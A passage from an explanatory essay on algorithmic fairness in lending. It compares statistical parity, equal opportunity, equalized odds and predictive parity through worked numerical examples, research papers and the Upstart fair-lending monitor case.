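In the five-band example, the lender expects to lose 0.3 units on each applicant at 0.74. It would break even on them if a public guarantee fund covered about 1.15 of the 4 units lost on each default. Lending to all 250 such applicants in group B would cost the fund 75 units on average and raise the group's approval rate from 45% to 70%, without reducing approvals in group A. Raising the rate to 75%, which would achieve parity, would bring the fund's total cost to 125 units. The cheapest parity rule cost only 70, but it took loans away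 from group A.

A fund that ignored group membership would also have to cover group A's 150 applicants at 0.74. This would cost 120 and bring approval rates to 90% and 70%, shrinking the gap by only a third. The US Federal Housing Administration provides a neutral guarantee of this kind by insuring mortgages for borrowers of any race. The borrowers pay premiums for this insurance.

Someone has to fund a guarantee meant to close a gap in approval rates, and the lender has no profit motive to do so. Corbett-Davies and colleagues do not estimate what their alternatives would cost or say who would pay for them. A better policy does not help the applicant at 0.74 if nobody adopts it. If no funding is available, the fair comparison is between parity and the existing gap.

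### Whose utility the threshold serves

The lender's break-even point leaves out what the loan is worth to the borrower. Suppose the lender gains 1 unit from a repaid loan and loses 4 on a default, so it breaks even at a repayment probability of 0.8. If the borrower also gains 1 unit from a loan she repays and loses 1 if she defaults, a repaid loan is worth 2 units to the two of them and a default costs them 5. Their joint break-even probability is 5/7, or about 0.71, so a loan with a 0.74 chance of repayment is worth making even though the lender would refuse it. If a default costs the borrower 6 units instead, the joint break-even probability is about 0.83, and the lender approves too many loans.

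Corbett-Davies and Goel accept that a bank's best threshold may differ from society's. They reply that the best rule is still a threshold once someone has decided how to weigh the two interests. A threshold of 0.71 would approve 90% of group A and 70% of group B, so counting the borrower's interests need not produce equal approval rates.

The objection is harder to answer if a loan is worth more in one group than in another. Corbett-Davies and colleagues mention that lending preferentially to minorities might make up for past under-investment and lead to a more productive distribution of wealth. Corbett-Davies and Goel accept that such long-run effects, or a shortage of capital, can justify different standards for different groups. They therefore don't defend one threshold in every case, but they still reject parity as the way to choose the thresholds.

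Their position has some force in the five-band example. If each loan to group B brought 0.3 units of wider benefit, the lender's expected loss at 0.74 would be worth bearing. But the benefit would not justify refusing group A's applicants at 0.84, as the cheapest parity rule does, unless the lender had too little money to serve both groups.

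## The case for equal approval rates

Defenders of parity argue that a lender can accurately estimate who will repay and still pass on an injustice that left some people less able to repay. They therefore question whether the estimated chance of repaying is the right basis for a loan, as defenders of a single threshold believe. The argument for parity is mainly about groups. The textbook chapter *Relative notions of fairness* likewise separates an individual's reasons to object to a decision from reasons to worry about how opportunities are distributed across groups.

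### Whether lenders can take the data at face value

*On the (im)possibility of fairness* (Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian, 2016) divides a decision into three spaces. The construct space holds the qualities the decision-maker would like to judge but nobody can see directly, such as how reliably a person manages debt. The observed space holds the data used in their place, such as a credit history, and the decision space holds the outcomes. Whether a decision is fair depends on how well the data reflect the hidden qualities, and the decision-maker has to make an assumption about that.

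One assumption is "what you see is what you get", meaning that the data closely reflect people's underlying qualities (the construct space), so a gap between groups in the data is real. The other is "we're all equal", meaning that the groups hardly differ in those qualities, so a gap in the data comes from how they were recorded. Friedler and colleagues allow a second reading, in which the groups do differ today but the decision-maker should treat them as equal because the difference comes from things outside people's control, such as local school quality.

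"On the (Im)possibility of Fairness" proves that if groups are about equally creditworthy, equal approval rates guarantee what it calls non-discrimination, meaning that the process as a whole has not pushed the groups apart. The groups start close together by assumption and end close together because of parity, even if the data used in between are biased. This is a strong point in parity's favour, since a lender could correct for biased records without knowing how biased they are.

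But the proof depends on the groups being equal. Friedler and colleagues also consider groups that really differ, with data that exaggerate the difference. Parity then discriminates against the better-performing group, whose members get worse decisions than less qualified people in the other group. A lender that trusts the exaggerated data discriminates against the other group instead. *Avoiding Disparity Amplification under Different Worldviews* (2018) argues that neither equal groups nor accurate data are likely in practice, and proposes a range of positions between the two assumptions, depending on how biased the data are. A lender that traced a third of a 30-point gap in approval rates to biased records might then aim to close about 10 points of it, and would aim for full parity only if biased records explained the whole gap.

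### When unequal prospects are unjust

*On the Moral Justification of Statistical Parity* (Hertweck, Heitz and Loi, 2020) distinguishes two meanings of "we're all equal". Groups might be equally able to repay today, or they might only have had equal potential at birth. The paper uses the term "life's bias" for what happens in between, such as schooling, family income and discrimination. Measurement bias comes later, when records misstate people's actual abilities.

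Their lending example comes from Reuben Binns. Suppose that women have repaid less often than men. Perhaps lenders gave men more leeway over late payments, so equally reliable women ended up with worse records. That is measurement bias, and a defender of a single threshold would also want to correct it. Or perhaps women are more often single parents, which makes repayment harder. In that case the records are accurate, and a woman with an estimate of 0.74 has a 74% chance of repaying. Only a moral argument can then support parity, and it runs roughly as follows.

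1. The groups had the same potential at birth.
2. Their repayment prospects differ now because of circumstances that their members did not choose.
3. It is unjust to make people bear a cost for something they are not responsible for.
4. A refused loan is such a cost, so lenders should not let the difference affect approval rates.

Philosophers disagree about how much the second and third premises cover. Luck egalitarians object to every inequality for which people are not responsible. John Rawls accepted inequalities that reflect natural talent, provided that class of birth plays no part and the worst-off benefit most. Others see nothing unjust in some unchosen advantages, such as having parents who read bedtime stories. Hertweck and colleagues think these theories still agree about many real cases, and that American society is arguably very unjust by both Rawlsian and luck egalitarian standards.

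The weakest step in the argument is the last one, which concludes from an injustice that rates should be equal. Hertweck and colleagues test this step with an invented disease. Discrimination has forced one group to live near polluting factories, so more of its babies will be born with a severe disorder. A prenatal test identifies every case, and a therapy cures the disorder but causes monthly migraines. That group gets the therapy more often, which breaks parity. Although the injustice is plain, nobody has a reason to want parity here, because equalising the rates would mean either withholding the cure from children who need it or giving migraines to children who don't.

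In their second case, drones rescue people from a flood. A drone saves more lives in the crowded city than in the suburbs, so a system that maximises lives saved might give the city group ten times the suburban group's chance of rescue. Injustice doesn't explain where people live, but everyone needs rescue equally, so Hertweck and colleagues think the suburban group has a claim to a more equal chance. They call this case less robust than the first and would accept a compromise between equal chances and the number of lives saved.

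As with the therapy, some applicants are better off without a loan, and as with the flood, the lender cannot tell in advance whom a loan will help. In the five-band example, the lender with a single threshold refuses 365 people in group B who would have repaid, against 171 in group A. These people have a complaint that nobody has in the therapy case. The cheapest parity rule spreads these refusals more evenly, with 291 in group B and 339 in group A, but adds 94 to the total.

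*Group Fairness Is Not Derivable From Justice* (2022) proves mathematically that, under its definitions, justice and group fairness are compatible only when justice is perfectly realised, and that otherwise one comes at the expense of the other. The paper does not define group fairness as a measurable statistic, so the proof does not directly concern approval rates.

### Credit as a gateway

Another argument for parity is based on what a loan makes possible. Most people need to borrow to buy a home or start a business. Those who get the loan can build up property, income and a record of repayment, which help them borrow again. A group that starts with less wealth has lower scores, gets fewer loans and accumulates less, so its children also apply with lower scores. Lenders' refusals therefore help preserve the gap between groups, even if every lender's estimates are accurate.

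Gupta, Kalampalikis and colleagues (2026) suggest in *First-See-Then-Design* that refusing a qualified applicant can do far more harm in a disadvantaged group, whose members often have fewer alternatives. They offer this as a reason to look beyond approval rates, but do not measure the difference in harm.

The gateway argument is much stronger for mortgages and business loans than for the unsecured personal loans in the audit. It also depends on borrowers repaying. About one in four borrowers with a 0.74 probability of repayment will default, and a family that loses its home has less wealth than before, so the size of the gain is an empirical question. Even a large gain would be a reason to lend more to group B, but no reason to refuse anyone in group A. A public guarantee could also increase lending to group B.

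### Counting what borrowers gain

Valdrighi and colleagues spell out the view of how decisions affect applicants that parity implies. Suppose that every refusal harms the applicant by the same amount and that an approval does no harm, even if the borrower later defaults. A group's average harm is then that amount times its refusal rate, so the groups' average harms are equal exactly when their approval rates are. Parity is therefore the right measure of equal treatment if a loan is equally good for everyone who gets it.

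Gupta and colleagues would drop that assumption. They assign a value to each combination of decision and outcome, separately for the lender and for the applicants. A third party, the social planner, judges how the applicants' benefits are distributed across groups. An egalitarian planner minimises the difference between the groups, and a Rawlsian planner maximises the average benefit of the worse-off group. Gupta and colleagues calculate the range of achievable trade-offs between the lender's profit and the planner's goal, and let the parties choose among them. They think that fixing a fairness constraint beforehand hides what is given up to meet it.

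The researchers tested this on five datasets, three of them about lending. On German credit records, with a separate rule for each group, the lender could keep about 98% of its maximum profit under the Rawlsian standard, but less than 75% if it closed the egalitarian gap completely. This is partly because the Rawlsian standard never requires the groups to end up equal. The percentages also depend on values that the researchers chose for each outcome, not values that borrowers reported.

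Gupta and colleagues also let the lender approve each applicant with a probability that rises with the applicant's score. This often improved the egalitarian trade-off. In their synthetic credit data, however, it did not help when the lender gained no more from a repaid loan than it lost on a default, as is usual in lending.

The same accounting applies to the five-band example. A borrower gains 1 unit by repaying a loan, loses 1 by defaulting, and neither gains nor loses if refused.

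| Rule | Group A approved | Group B approved | Lender's profit | Average benefit, group A | Average benefit, group B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One threshold at 0.8 | 75% | 45% | 600 | 0.61 | 0.35 |
| Statistical parity, cheapest way | 55% | 55% | 530 | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| Raise group B to 70% | 75% | 70% | 525 | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| Raise group B to 75% | 75% | 75% | 475 | 0.61 | 0.48 |

Raising group B's approval rate to 70% costs the lender only 5 units more than the cheapest parity rule and is better for both groups, although it leaves a 5-point gap. Closing that gap would cost another 50 units of profit and add almost nothing to group B's benefit, since the new borrowers have only a 60% chance of repaying.

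These results depend on the cost of default. If a default cost the borrower 3 units instead of 1, the average borrower at 0.74 would be slightly worse off with a loan than without one. Every rule in the table that lends to more of group B would then harm that group.

### Meeting parity with the wrong people

Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, argue that parity is not enough to make decisions fair. Their principle is that a decision-maker should treat similar people similarly, using a public measure of who counts as similar for the task. Parity puts no limit on which members of a group the lender approves. A lender that wanted to discredit group B could keep approval rates equal by approving the group's 550 applicants least likely to repay, of whom only 66% would do so, and then cite the defaults as grounds for refusing the group in future.

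The same thing can happen without malice. Hardt and colleagues note that a lender may choose borrowers well in one group and badly in the other because it has little data on the second. If the lender could not rank group B at all and approved 55% of it by lottery, 76% of those approved would repay, compared with 86% if it chose the best 55%. The lender would then lose 99 units on group B instead of earning 165.

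Räz (2021), in *Group Fairness*, re-examined the arguments in both papers and found the case against parity "rather weak". That seems right for this objection, which shows only that parity needs to be combined with another rule. A lender that seeks profit and can rank its applicants will approve the best applicants in each group anyway.

Dwork and colleagues combine parity between groups with similar treatment of similar people within each group. They match each member of the disadvantaged group as closely as possible to members of the other group, and give each person the treatment of their matches. One reason they suggest for comparing the strongest members of one group with the strongest of the other is that ordinary measures may miss potential that people lacked the resources to develop.

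They also show how a minority could be excluded without parity. Suppose a minority makes up a tenth of the population, and nearly all its members have low credit scores, as do a tenth of the majority. An advertiser shows people with low scores a less attractive loan. If the advertiser were hostile to the minority, it could replace that advert with an insulting message, which would drive away almost all the minority but only a tenth of the majority. It would still be treating people with similar scores alike, so only a comparison between the groups would reveal the exclusion.

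Another of their objections, that parity for a group does not imply parity within it, is harder to answer. If there were equal numbers of Black women, Black men, white women and white men, a lender could approve 20% of Black women and of white men, and 80% of Black men and of white women. Both races and both sexes would then have an approval rate of 50%. The lender can also check the combinations, but the groups shrink with every characteristic added. Equal opportunity has the same weakness.

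### Forbidding the perfect predictor

Hardt and colleagues also object that parity rules out lending to exactly the people who will repay, unless the groups repay at equal rates. They think such lending could hardly count as discriminatory, since the decisions match what actually happens.

No lender comes close to perfect foresight, but the objection is one of principle, so the inaccuracy of real models does not answer it. A better reply is that perfect foresight shows only who will repay under present conditions. If single parents default more often because lenders give them less leeway, or because childcare is expensive, a perfect predictor would reproduce that effect. Equal opportunity, equalized odds and calibration all take repayment as given, so parity is the only one of the usual criteria that can reflect an injustice that lowered repayment itself. Räz also argues that parity plays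 a distinctive role, and discusses how to balance it against other fairness considerations.

This reply justifies concern about the gap, but not closing it with loans. If a lender could predict repayment perfectly, parity would require it to refuse people who will repay or lend to people who will default. If a default leaves the borrower worse off than a refusal, neither helps anyone, as in the therapy case. Hardt and colleagues' objection therefore holds where default hurts the borrower, but it is weaker if easier terms would have let the same person repay.

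### Levelling down

Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, object to parity when a lender achieves it by making the better-off group worse off without helping the other group. They blame the habit of measuring fairness only as a gap between groups, which they call "strict egalitarianism by default". In their view, levelling down in this way harms people needlessly, stigmatises, wastes a chance to improve the position of disadvantaged groups and conflicts with most theories of justice. They accept that it might sometimes be justified, but argue that developers do not collect the evidence needed to show this.

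In the five-band example, the parity rule that costs the lender least partly levels down. It approves fewer applicants in both groups than a rule that reaches parity by raising only group B's approval rate, so the extra refusals in group A benefit only the lender.

The levelling-down objection is weaker when the lender has a fixed amount to lend, because refusing a loan in group A can fund one in group B. *Resource-constrained Fairness* (2024) separates the levelling down that a limited budget makes unavoidable from any that the fairness method adds.

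One reply is to keep parity but add a rule that no group's approval rate may fall. In the example, the lender would then have to raise group B to 75%, as in the last row of the table. Mittelstadt and colleagues instead propose minimum rates for every group, which they call levelling up. With a 70% minimum, the lender would raise group B to 70% and leave group A at 75%, as in the third row of the table. A Rawlsian standard is similar because it counts only improvements for the worse-off group.

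Measuring something different does not prevent levelling down if the aim is still to equalise it between groups. *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* (2024) considers a standard that compares the share of people in each group who have enough of some good. A decision-maker could meet it by lowering that share to the same level in every group. Requiring a minimum, rather than equality, protects against this.

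A minimum rate therefore answers the levelling-down objection by giving up exact equality, and many defenders of parity could accept that. But it does not answer the main complaint of those who favour a single threshold. With a 70% minimum, the lender approves everyone in group B with a 0.74 chance of repaying and refuses 150 people in group A with the same chance. The usual justification is that applicants in group B have had to overcome more, but that is true only on average. Some of the 150 grew up poor or are raising children alone, and the argument from responsibility applies equally to them. Applied consistently, that argument supports help based on people's circumstances, which would narrow the gap between the groups but might not close it.

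## The case for equal approval among people who would repay

An applicant who would have repaid a loan has a stronger complaint about being refused than one who would have defaulted. Hardt and colleagues base their standard, equal opportunity, on this difference. It requires the lender to give everyone who would repay the same chance of a loan, whatever their group, but allows a group with fewer such people to receive fewer loans. The standard therefore lies between a single threshold and equal approval rates.

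### Why repayment should set the standard

Equal opportunity avoids Hardt and colleagues' objection to parity, because it lets a lender with perfect foresight lend to exactly the people who will repay. But when the lender has only estimates, the most profitable way to meet the standard can reduce lending to the repayers it is meant to protect. In the five-band example, the single threshold gives loans to 1,080 people who would repay, and equal opportunity to only 973. Group A loses 168 of these loans and group B gains 61. The lender could instead keep all its loans to group A, which reach 79.9% of the group's repayers, and approve the same share of group B's repayers, but that would reduce its profit by 119 instead of 65.

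The other main reason, given by Hardt and colleagues, is that the lender should bear the burden of poor prediction, because it can invest in better data and the applicants cannot. Under a single threshold, the burden may fall on applicants instead, since a lender that cannot tell good risks from bad ones in a small group may refuse the whole group.

In the earlier example of two identical groups, the lender had the same imprecise estimate, 0.75, for everyone in group B. It refused them all, earned 200 from group A, and would have paid up to 0.20 units per applicant for good data.

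Under equal opportunity, the lender must lend to 48% of the repayers in both groups. In group B, it can do this only by lending to 480 people at random, which loses 120 and cuts its total profit to 80. Good data on group B would still raise its profit to 400, so the data are now worth 0.32 per applicant in that group. Under equalized odds they are worth 0.40, because a lender that can only guess in group B must also guess in group A, and it then does best by lending to nobody. Hardt and colleagues point out that this stronger incentive does not shrink with the size of the group. If group B had only 100 applicants, equal opportunity would cost the lender 12, while equalized odds would still cost it its entire profit of 200.

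In this example, parity also gives the lender an incentive to obtain the data by making it worth 0.30 per applicant. But parity can hurt applicants as well as the lender. If group B had more than five-thirds as many applicants as group A, the lender's cheapest way to meet equal opportunity without better data would be to refuse everyone, including the 400 good risks in group A.

### Group thresholds and lotteries

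The difference between equal opportunity and equalized odds is easiest to see on a graph. Each possible threshold gives a point, with the share of defaulters the lender approves on the horizontal axis and the share of repayers it approves on the vertical axis. As the threshold falls, the point moves from the bottom left, where the lender refuses everyone, to the top right, where it approves everyone. This traces a curve for each group, called an ROC curve, and a better predictor has a curve closer to the top left corner.

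In this sketch of the five-band example, each letter marks a threshold for that group, and the dots show what a lottery would achieve.

```
Share of repayers approved
100% |                                                  *
     |                                    A          .
     |                                             .
     |                                          .
 80% |                       A                .
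     |                         B           .
     |                                   .
     |                                .
 60% |            A                 .
     |                           .
     |           B             .
     |                      .
 40% |                    .
     |    A            .
     |    B          .
     |            .
 20% |          .
     | B     .
     |     .
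     |  .
  0% |*-------------------------------------------------
      0%                       50%                      100%
                 Share of defaulters approved
```

Equal opportunity requires the lender to approve the same share of people who would repay in each group. Each group's curve passes through every possible share, so the lender can choose one and read off a threshold for each group. It needs a lottery only when several applicants tie at the threshold. At the most profitable share, 60.2%, the lender approves 25% of defaulters in group A and 31% in group B.

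Equalized odds requires both groups to be at the same point, with equal approval rates among repayers and among defaulters. Apart from the corners, the two curves cross only once, where the lender would approve 24% of repayers and 6% of defaulters and earn about 294, roughly half its maximum. To do better, it has to randomise. In the method of Hardt and colleagues, the lender sets two thresholds for a group, approves everyone above the upper one and approves people between the two at random with a fixed probability. This can take a group to any point between its curve and the lottery line, but never above its curve. The best common point is therefore on whichever curve is lower.

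Group B's curve is lower over most of the graph because the estimates separate its repayers from its defaulters less well. The best rule keeps group B's approval rates the same as under the single threshold, at 52.2% of repayers and 21.6% of defaulters, and lowers group A's rates to match. Group A's overall approval rate falls from 75% to 48%, nobody in group B gains a loan, and profit falls to 512, which is less than under parity. Hardt and colleagues also found in the credit-score study that equalized odds made lending more cautious and cost more than twice as much as equal opportunity, since the lender had to classify every group as poorly as the group that was hardest to classify.

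### The rival demand: an approval that means the same in every group

A different standard starts from the decision and asks how the people who received it turn out. *Algorithmic Fairness with Feedback* (2023) puts the idea as a requirement that people who receive the same decision be similarly deserving. For loans, it requires

Pr(would repay | approved, group A) = Pr(would repay | approved, group B)

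This is predictive parity. If it holds, knowing an approved borrower's group gives no further information about their chance of repaying. Calibrated scores do not guarantee it. Under the single threshold in the five-band example, 90.8% of group A's approved borrowers repay, compared with 88.7% of group B's.

The two demands were at the center of a public dispute in 2016 over COMPAS, a tool that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica found that it wrongly rated Black defendants as high-risk nearly twice as often as white ones. Its developer, Northpointe, replied that the tool should be judged on whether its ratings were equally reliable for both races, not on its error rates, and that it met this standard.

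Both sides could be right about the numbers, because the two standards conflict whenever base rates differ. Write v for the share of approved borrowers who repay. As before, b is the base rate, and t and f are the approval rates among people who would repay and people who would default. Then

v = b × t / (b × t + (1 − b) × f)

which rearranges to

f / t = b / (1 − b) × (1 − v) / v

If v is the same in both groups and b is not, then f / t must differ, so t and f cannot both be equal. The only exception is to approve no defaulters, which no real lender can do. The group with the higher base rate has the higher f / t because it has fewer defaulters, so the same mix of approved borrowers includes a larger share of that group's defaulters.

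Under the derivation in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017), a lender must give up one of three things: equal repayment among the approved, equal treatment of repayers or equal treatment of defaulters. It can therefore satisfy both equal opportunity and predictive parity if it treats defaulters unequally. But this would be an odd way to lend, because in the five-band example the lender would have to deliberately choose weaker borrowers in group A to match group B's repayment rate, and its profit would fall to about 412.

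The table compares the cheapest way of meeting each standard. Each cell gives group A's figure first.

| Rule | Approved | Repayers approved | Defaulters approved | Approved who repay | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One threshold | 75%, 45% | 79.9%, 52.2% | 46.6%, 21.6% | 90.8%, 88.7% | 600 |
| Equal opportunity | 55%, 53.2% | 60.2%, 60.2% | 25.0%, 30.7% | 93.3%, 86.4% | 535 |
| Equalized odds | 47.7%, 45% | 52.2%, 52.2% | 21.6%, 21.6% | 93.3%, 88.7% | 512 |
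| Predictive parity | 75%, 30.9% | 79.9%, 36.7% | 46.6%, 12.0% | 90.8%, 90.8% | 572 |

### How predictive parity can hurt the disadvantaged group

Predictive parity costs the lender least of the criteria in the table, but it disadvantages group B. The lender keeps all its loans to group A and refuses 141 of the 200 people in group B with an 84% chance of repaying, although it lends to everyone in group A with the same chance. Refusing these applicants raises the repayment rate among group B's borrowers to match group A's.

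Baumann, Hannák and Heitz (2022), in *Enforcing Group Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making*, worked out the most profitable lending rules when approved borrowers in each group must repay at the same rate. They simulated a bank that gains 7 on a repaid loan and loses 3 on a default, so it breaks even on a borrower with a 30% chance of repaying. The two groups were equally large, with overall repayment rates of 39% and 60%. With a single threshold, 51% of approved borrowers repaid in the first group and 63% in the second. To equalise these rates at 60%, the bank raised the threshold to 44% for the first, disadvantaged group and cut it to 8% for the second.

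Whether the disadvantaged group's threshold rises or falls depends on how the estimates are spread. It fell in another simulated population, where the base rates were 58% and 60%. But Baumann and colleagues expect a higher threshold to be common in practice, because a disadvantaged group usually has the lower repayment rate when a lender applies one threshold to groups whose estimates have similarly shaped distributions.

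When the better-off group was a tenth of the size of the other, changing the large group's threshold cost the bank more, so it settled on a common repayment rate of 56%. Lending to everyone in the small group would have given a rate of 60%, so the bank had to lower that group's rate. The most profitable way was to refuse applicants with more than an 84% chance of repaying and lend to all the others, even those almost certain to default. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning*, the dissertation that includes this work, questions whether constraints that leave some subgroups so much worse off are appropriate. Zeng, Dobriban and Cheng (2022), in *Fair Bayes-Optimal Classifiers Under Predictive Parity*, proved that the best rule is a simple threshold for each group if the groups differ only moderately, and found that it may not be if they differ widely.

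Benger and Ligett (2026), in *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores*, measured the accuracy lost by meeting the standard on US credit-score data for white and Black people. They used a stricter version, under which the share who would repay must also be equal among the people the lender refuses. Their unconstrained rule approved anyone more likely than not to repay and had an accuracy of 0.8819. Among those it approved, 91% of white and 79% of Black people repaid. Among those it refused, 20% of white and 13% of Black people would have repaid.

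The best rule under the stricter standard had an accuracy of 0.8676. In both groups, 91% of the approved repaid and 23% of the refused would have repaid. The rule for Black applicants was still a threshold, but a higher one, because the repayment rate among those approved had to rise by 12 points. No threshold could produce the required rates for white applicants, so the lender would have to decide some of their cases partly by chance.

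The 1.4-point loss gives equal weight to defaults and to rejected applicants who would have repaid. If a default costs a lender several times as much as a rejected good applicant, the lender could lose a quite different share of its profit.

### Who would have repaid?

The main objection to equal opportunity is that lenders cannot identify everyone who would repay, because they learn whether someone repays only after lending to them. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) shows that a lender measuring equal opportunity among its own borrowers will always find a gap of zero, since it approved them all. Predictive parity does not have this problem, because it concerns only people who got loans.

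Kallus and Zhou (2018) proved in *Residual Unfairness in Fair Machine Learning from Prejudiced Data* that if earlier lenders screened one group more harshly, approval thresholds that equalise opportunity among the applicants they accepted can still disadvantage that group. In their simulated loan market, the threshold for the disadvantaged group was always higher than it would have been with complete data.

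Even with complete data, the cause of a gap would remain unknown. Hardt and colleagues constructed two imaginary worlds. In one, the best score combines financial behaviour with group membership, or a stand-in for it such as the language spoken at home. In the other, the case described earlier, only wealth matters. Many people would object to the first score and accept the second, yet scores, repayment and group membership are related in the same way in both worlds, so equalized odds requires the same correction in each. Hardt and colleagues therefore treat a violation as grounds for investigation rather than proof of unfairness.

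They also warn that repayment records may be biased. If women's records are worse only because lenders gave men more leeway, a lender that equalises approval among people recorded as repaying will leave out women who are just as reliable.

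## The case that better models remove much of the conflict

The worked examples of what parity costs assume that the lender has the best estimates its data allow. Real lenders' estimates are usually worse than that, and different flawed models make different mistakes. A lender can therefore often narrow the gap in approval rates between groups by switching to a model that makes different mistakes, with little or no loss of profit. On this view, a lender has to give up profit for parity only if it already predicts as well as it can.

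### Equally good models with different gaps

Black, Koepke and colleagues (2024) argue in *Less Discriminatory Algorithms* that a prediction problem can have many equally accurate models, which computer scientists call model multiplicity. Suppose the best model anyone can train misjudges one applicant in ten. In a pool of ten people, ten models could share that error rate while each misjudges a different person. With thousands of applicants, there are far more ways to spread the mistakes, and some of them leave a smaller gap between groups. A less discriminatory alternative is a model that performs about as well as the lender's own with a meaningfully smaller gap in approval rates.

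In the five-band example, suppose the lender's model misclassifies group A's 150 applicants in the 0.74 band as good risks. The lender earns 555 instead of 600 and approves 90% of group A and 45% of group B. With another model that makes the same error for 150 people in group B, the lender also earns 555 but approves 75% of group A and 60% of group B, which reduces the gap from 45 points to 15.

Black and colleagues argue that when a model has a disparate impact, there is "almost always" another that performs equally well and has a smaller gap between groups. If hundreds of models perform equally well, a developer who never looked at the gap is unlikely to have picked the one with the smallest. Black and colleagues accept that a perfect model would have no errors to redistribute, and that a large reduction in the gap is not guaranteed.

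But the second model avoids a loss of profit only in comparison with the first. A lender able to find it might also find the model that earns 600 with a gap of 30 points, and starting from that model, each point of narrowing costs at least 2 units of profit. When a lender finds a better model, somebody still has to decide how much of the improvement should go to raising profit and how much to narrowing the gap.

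The second model also narrows the gap by misjudging group B applicants. Of the 150 extra borrowers, about 39 will default. Caro and Nelson (2024), in *The Arity of Disparity*, give an extreme example of an imaginary scoring machine that uses a weighted coin flip to decide on applicants in one group who have no credit history. The machine achieves parity, so a search for models based on parity alone would select it. They propose that lenders limit the gaps in both approval rates and accuracy, with a limit that depends on the model's overall performance.

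### How to search, and what one search found

Building a model involves many choices, such as which past loans to learn from, which variables to include and how long to train, and each choice rules out other models. A developer who wants a smaller gap can revisit these choices, train more models and measure the gap for each. Black and colleagues point out that this requires data on race or sex for testing but not for training. They cite a tool, tried by Coston and others on criminal risk scores, that found models with accuracy within 1% of the original and a racial gap in selection rates more than 10% smaller.

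Gillis, Meursault and Ustun (2024), in *Operationalizing the Search for Less Discriminatory Alternatives in Fair Lending*, developed an exhaustive search for linear models, which add up weighted inputs and approve anyone whose total is high enough. Their program looks for the weights that give the smallest gap without refusing a larger share of repayers or approving a larger share of defaulters than the lender's model does. A single limit on accuracy would not protect the lender, because an approved defaulter costs it more than a refused repayer. If the program finds no better alternative, it can prove that no linear model would do better on those data, which helps a lender that wants to show its gap is unavoidable.

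They minimised the difference between groups in how often applicants who would repay are refused, which is the gap equal opportunity targets. The results therefore bear on approval rates only indirectly, although the program can also minimise an approval gap.

Gillis and colleagues ran 18 searches, using three datasets, two kinds of starting model and three market conditions. They trained the lender's model on 60% of each dataset, searched for alternatives on another 20% and treated the last 20% as new applicants. They compared people who have short credit files with everyone else in the FICO data, and men with women in the other two datasets. The income dataset records who earns a high income, which some lenders predict for applicants without a credit history, so "repayers" in that dataset are high earners.

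The table shows results on new applicants when the starting model was a logistic regression, a standard scoring method, and market conditions had not changed. Each cell lists the result for the lender's model first and the alternative second.

| Data | Gap between groups | Repayers refused | Defaulters approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| FICO, 10,459 people | 10.2%, 2.3% | 51.2%, 52.1% | 11.6%, 12.6% |
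| German credit, 1,000 people | 6.9%, 4.7% | 42.4%, 20.9% | 34.4%, 62.3% |
| US income, 32,561 people | 4.7%, 4.3% | 84.1%, 82.8% | 1.2%, 1.1% |

The program found a smaller gap all 18 times on the data used for searching, and the gap was still smaller in 15 cases on new applicants. The limits on errors held up much less well. The alternative approved a larger share of defaulters than the lender's model in 15 of the 18 cases, though it also usually refused fewer repayers.

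Small differences like these can matter to a lender. Gillis and colleagues use a rule of thumb that three good loans make up for one bad one. In the FICO row, if 1,000 applicants would repay and 1,000 would default, the lender's model approves 488 repayers and 116 defaulters, for a profit equal to that of 488 − (3 × 116) = 140 good loans. The alternative approves 479 and 126, for a profit of 479 − (3 × 126) = 101, which is 28% less. Changes of one point could be due to chance in a test group of about 2,000 people, but a lender with thin margins has reason to ask for more than "about the same accuracy" before it switches.

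### A search at a working lender

Upstart, an online lender, uses a model whose inputs include borrowers' higher education. Civil rights groups worried that the model disadvantaged Black applicants. In December 2020 Upstart agreed with two of these groups, the NAACP Legal Defense Fund and the Student Borrower Protection Center, to appoint the law firm Relman Colfax as an independent monitor. Black and colleagues describe in detail the monitor's search for less discriminatory models, and two of them advised the Legal Defense Fund during it.

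The monitor found no variables that were close stand-ins for race or other protected characteristics, but Upstart's model approved Black applicants significantly less often than white ones. The monitor then trained models using different subsets of Upstart's variables and different training settings. It would not recommend a model that created a new gap for another protected group.

The monitor judged the alternative models by Upstart's own error measure, which covers both defaults and early repayment. The measure varies with the data used to test the model, and the monitor reasoned that an alternative whose error fell within that range of variation served the business about as well as the original. One alternative stayed within the 68% range, 10 points either side of the original, and significantly reduced the approval gaps for Black and Hispanic applicants. Another reduced them further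 but fell within only the wider 95% range, 20 points either side.

Upstart rejected the alternative proposed by the monitor, Relman Colfax, claiming that it would "unacceptably compromise the accuracy" of its models. Upstart proposed its own alternative, but the monitor did not validate its benefits, and the parties reached an impasse. The search had taken almost two years, and the monitor reported that Upstart had updated its model before the analyses were complete, so the monitor's alternative was already out of date.

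Both sides had a point. Upstart had been willing to deploy its own model without knowing its performance any more precisely, but a difference too small to detect in one test can still cost money on every loan. The monitor's standard depends on how much data a lender has, so a small lender with a wide range of uncertainty would have to accept worse alternatives than a large one. The search shows that models with smaller gaps were available to a real business, but not that the business could use them without losing money.

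Most lenders search less thoroughly for fairer models. Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026), in *The Fair Lending Model*, interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and outside vendors who work on fair lending in the United States. Most who described a method said their firms drop one variable at a time and retrain the model. A few described building thousands of candidate models and choosing the fairest of those that performed within 1–2% of the best.

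Many also said their firms would accept almost no loss of performance. One recalled modellers who treated a change of 0.000001 in a measure of ranking accuracy as meaningful. Others objected that the same firms let a model's performance slip by 2.5% or 5% over time before retraining it. Some firms also withhold race data and bias test results from the people who build the models, so an engineer may learn that a model must change without learning what is wrong with it. These habits suggest many lenders could still narrow their gaps without losing much performance.

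### Repairing a scorecard

A lender can also keep its model and look for the variables that produce the gap. Hurlin, Pérignon and Saurin (2024), in *The Fairness of Credit Scoring Models*, did this with a database of retail borrowers, comparing men and women. They first test statistically whether the gap could be due to chance. Then, for each variable, they give every applicant the same value and rerun the test, repeating this for a range of values, such as each age from 25 to 62. If some value makes the gap statistically insignificant, the lender can fix the variable at that value for everyone without retraining the model.

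This works because fixing one variable breaks up combinations, such as income, sector and employment history, that together stand in for an applicant's sex.

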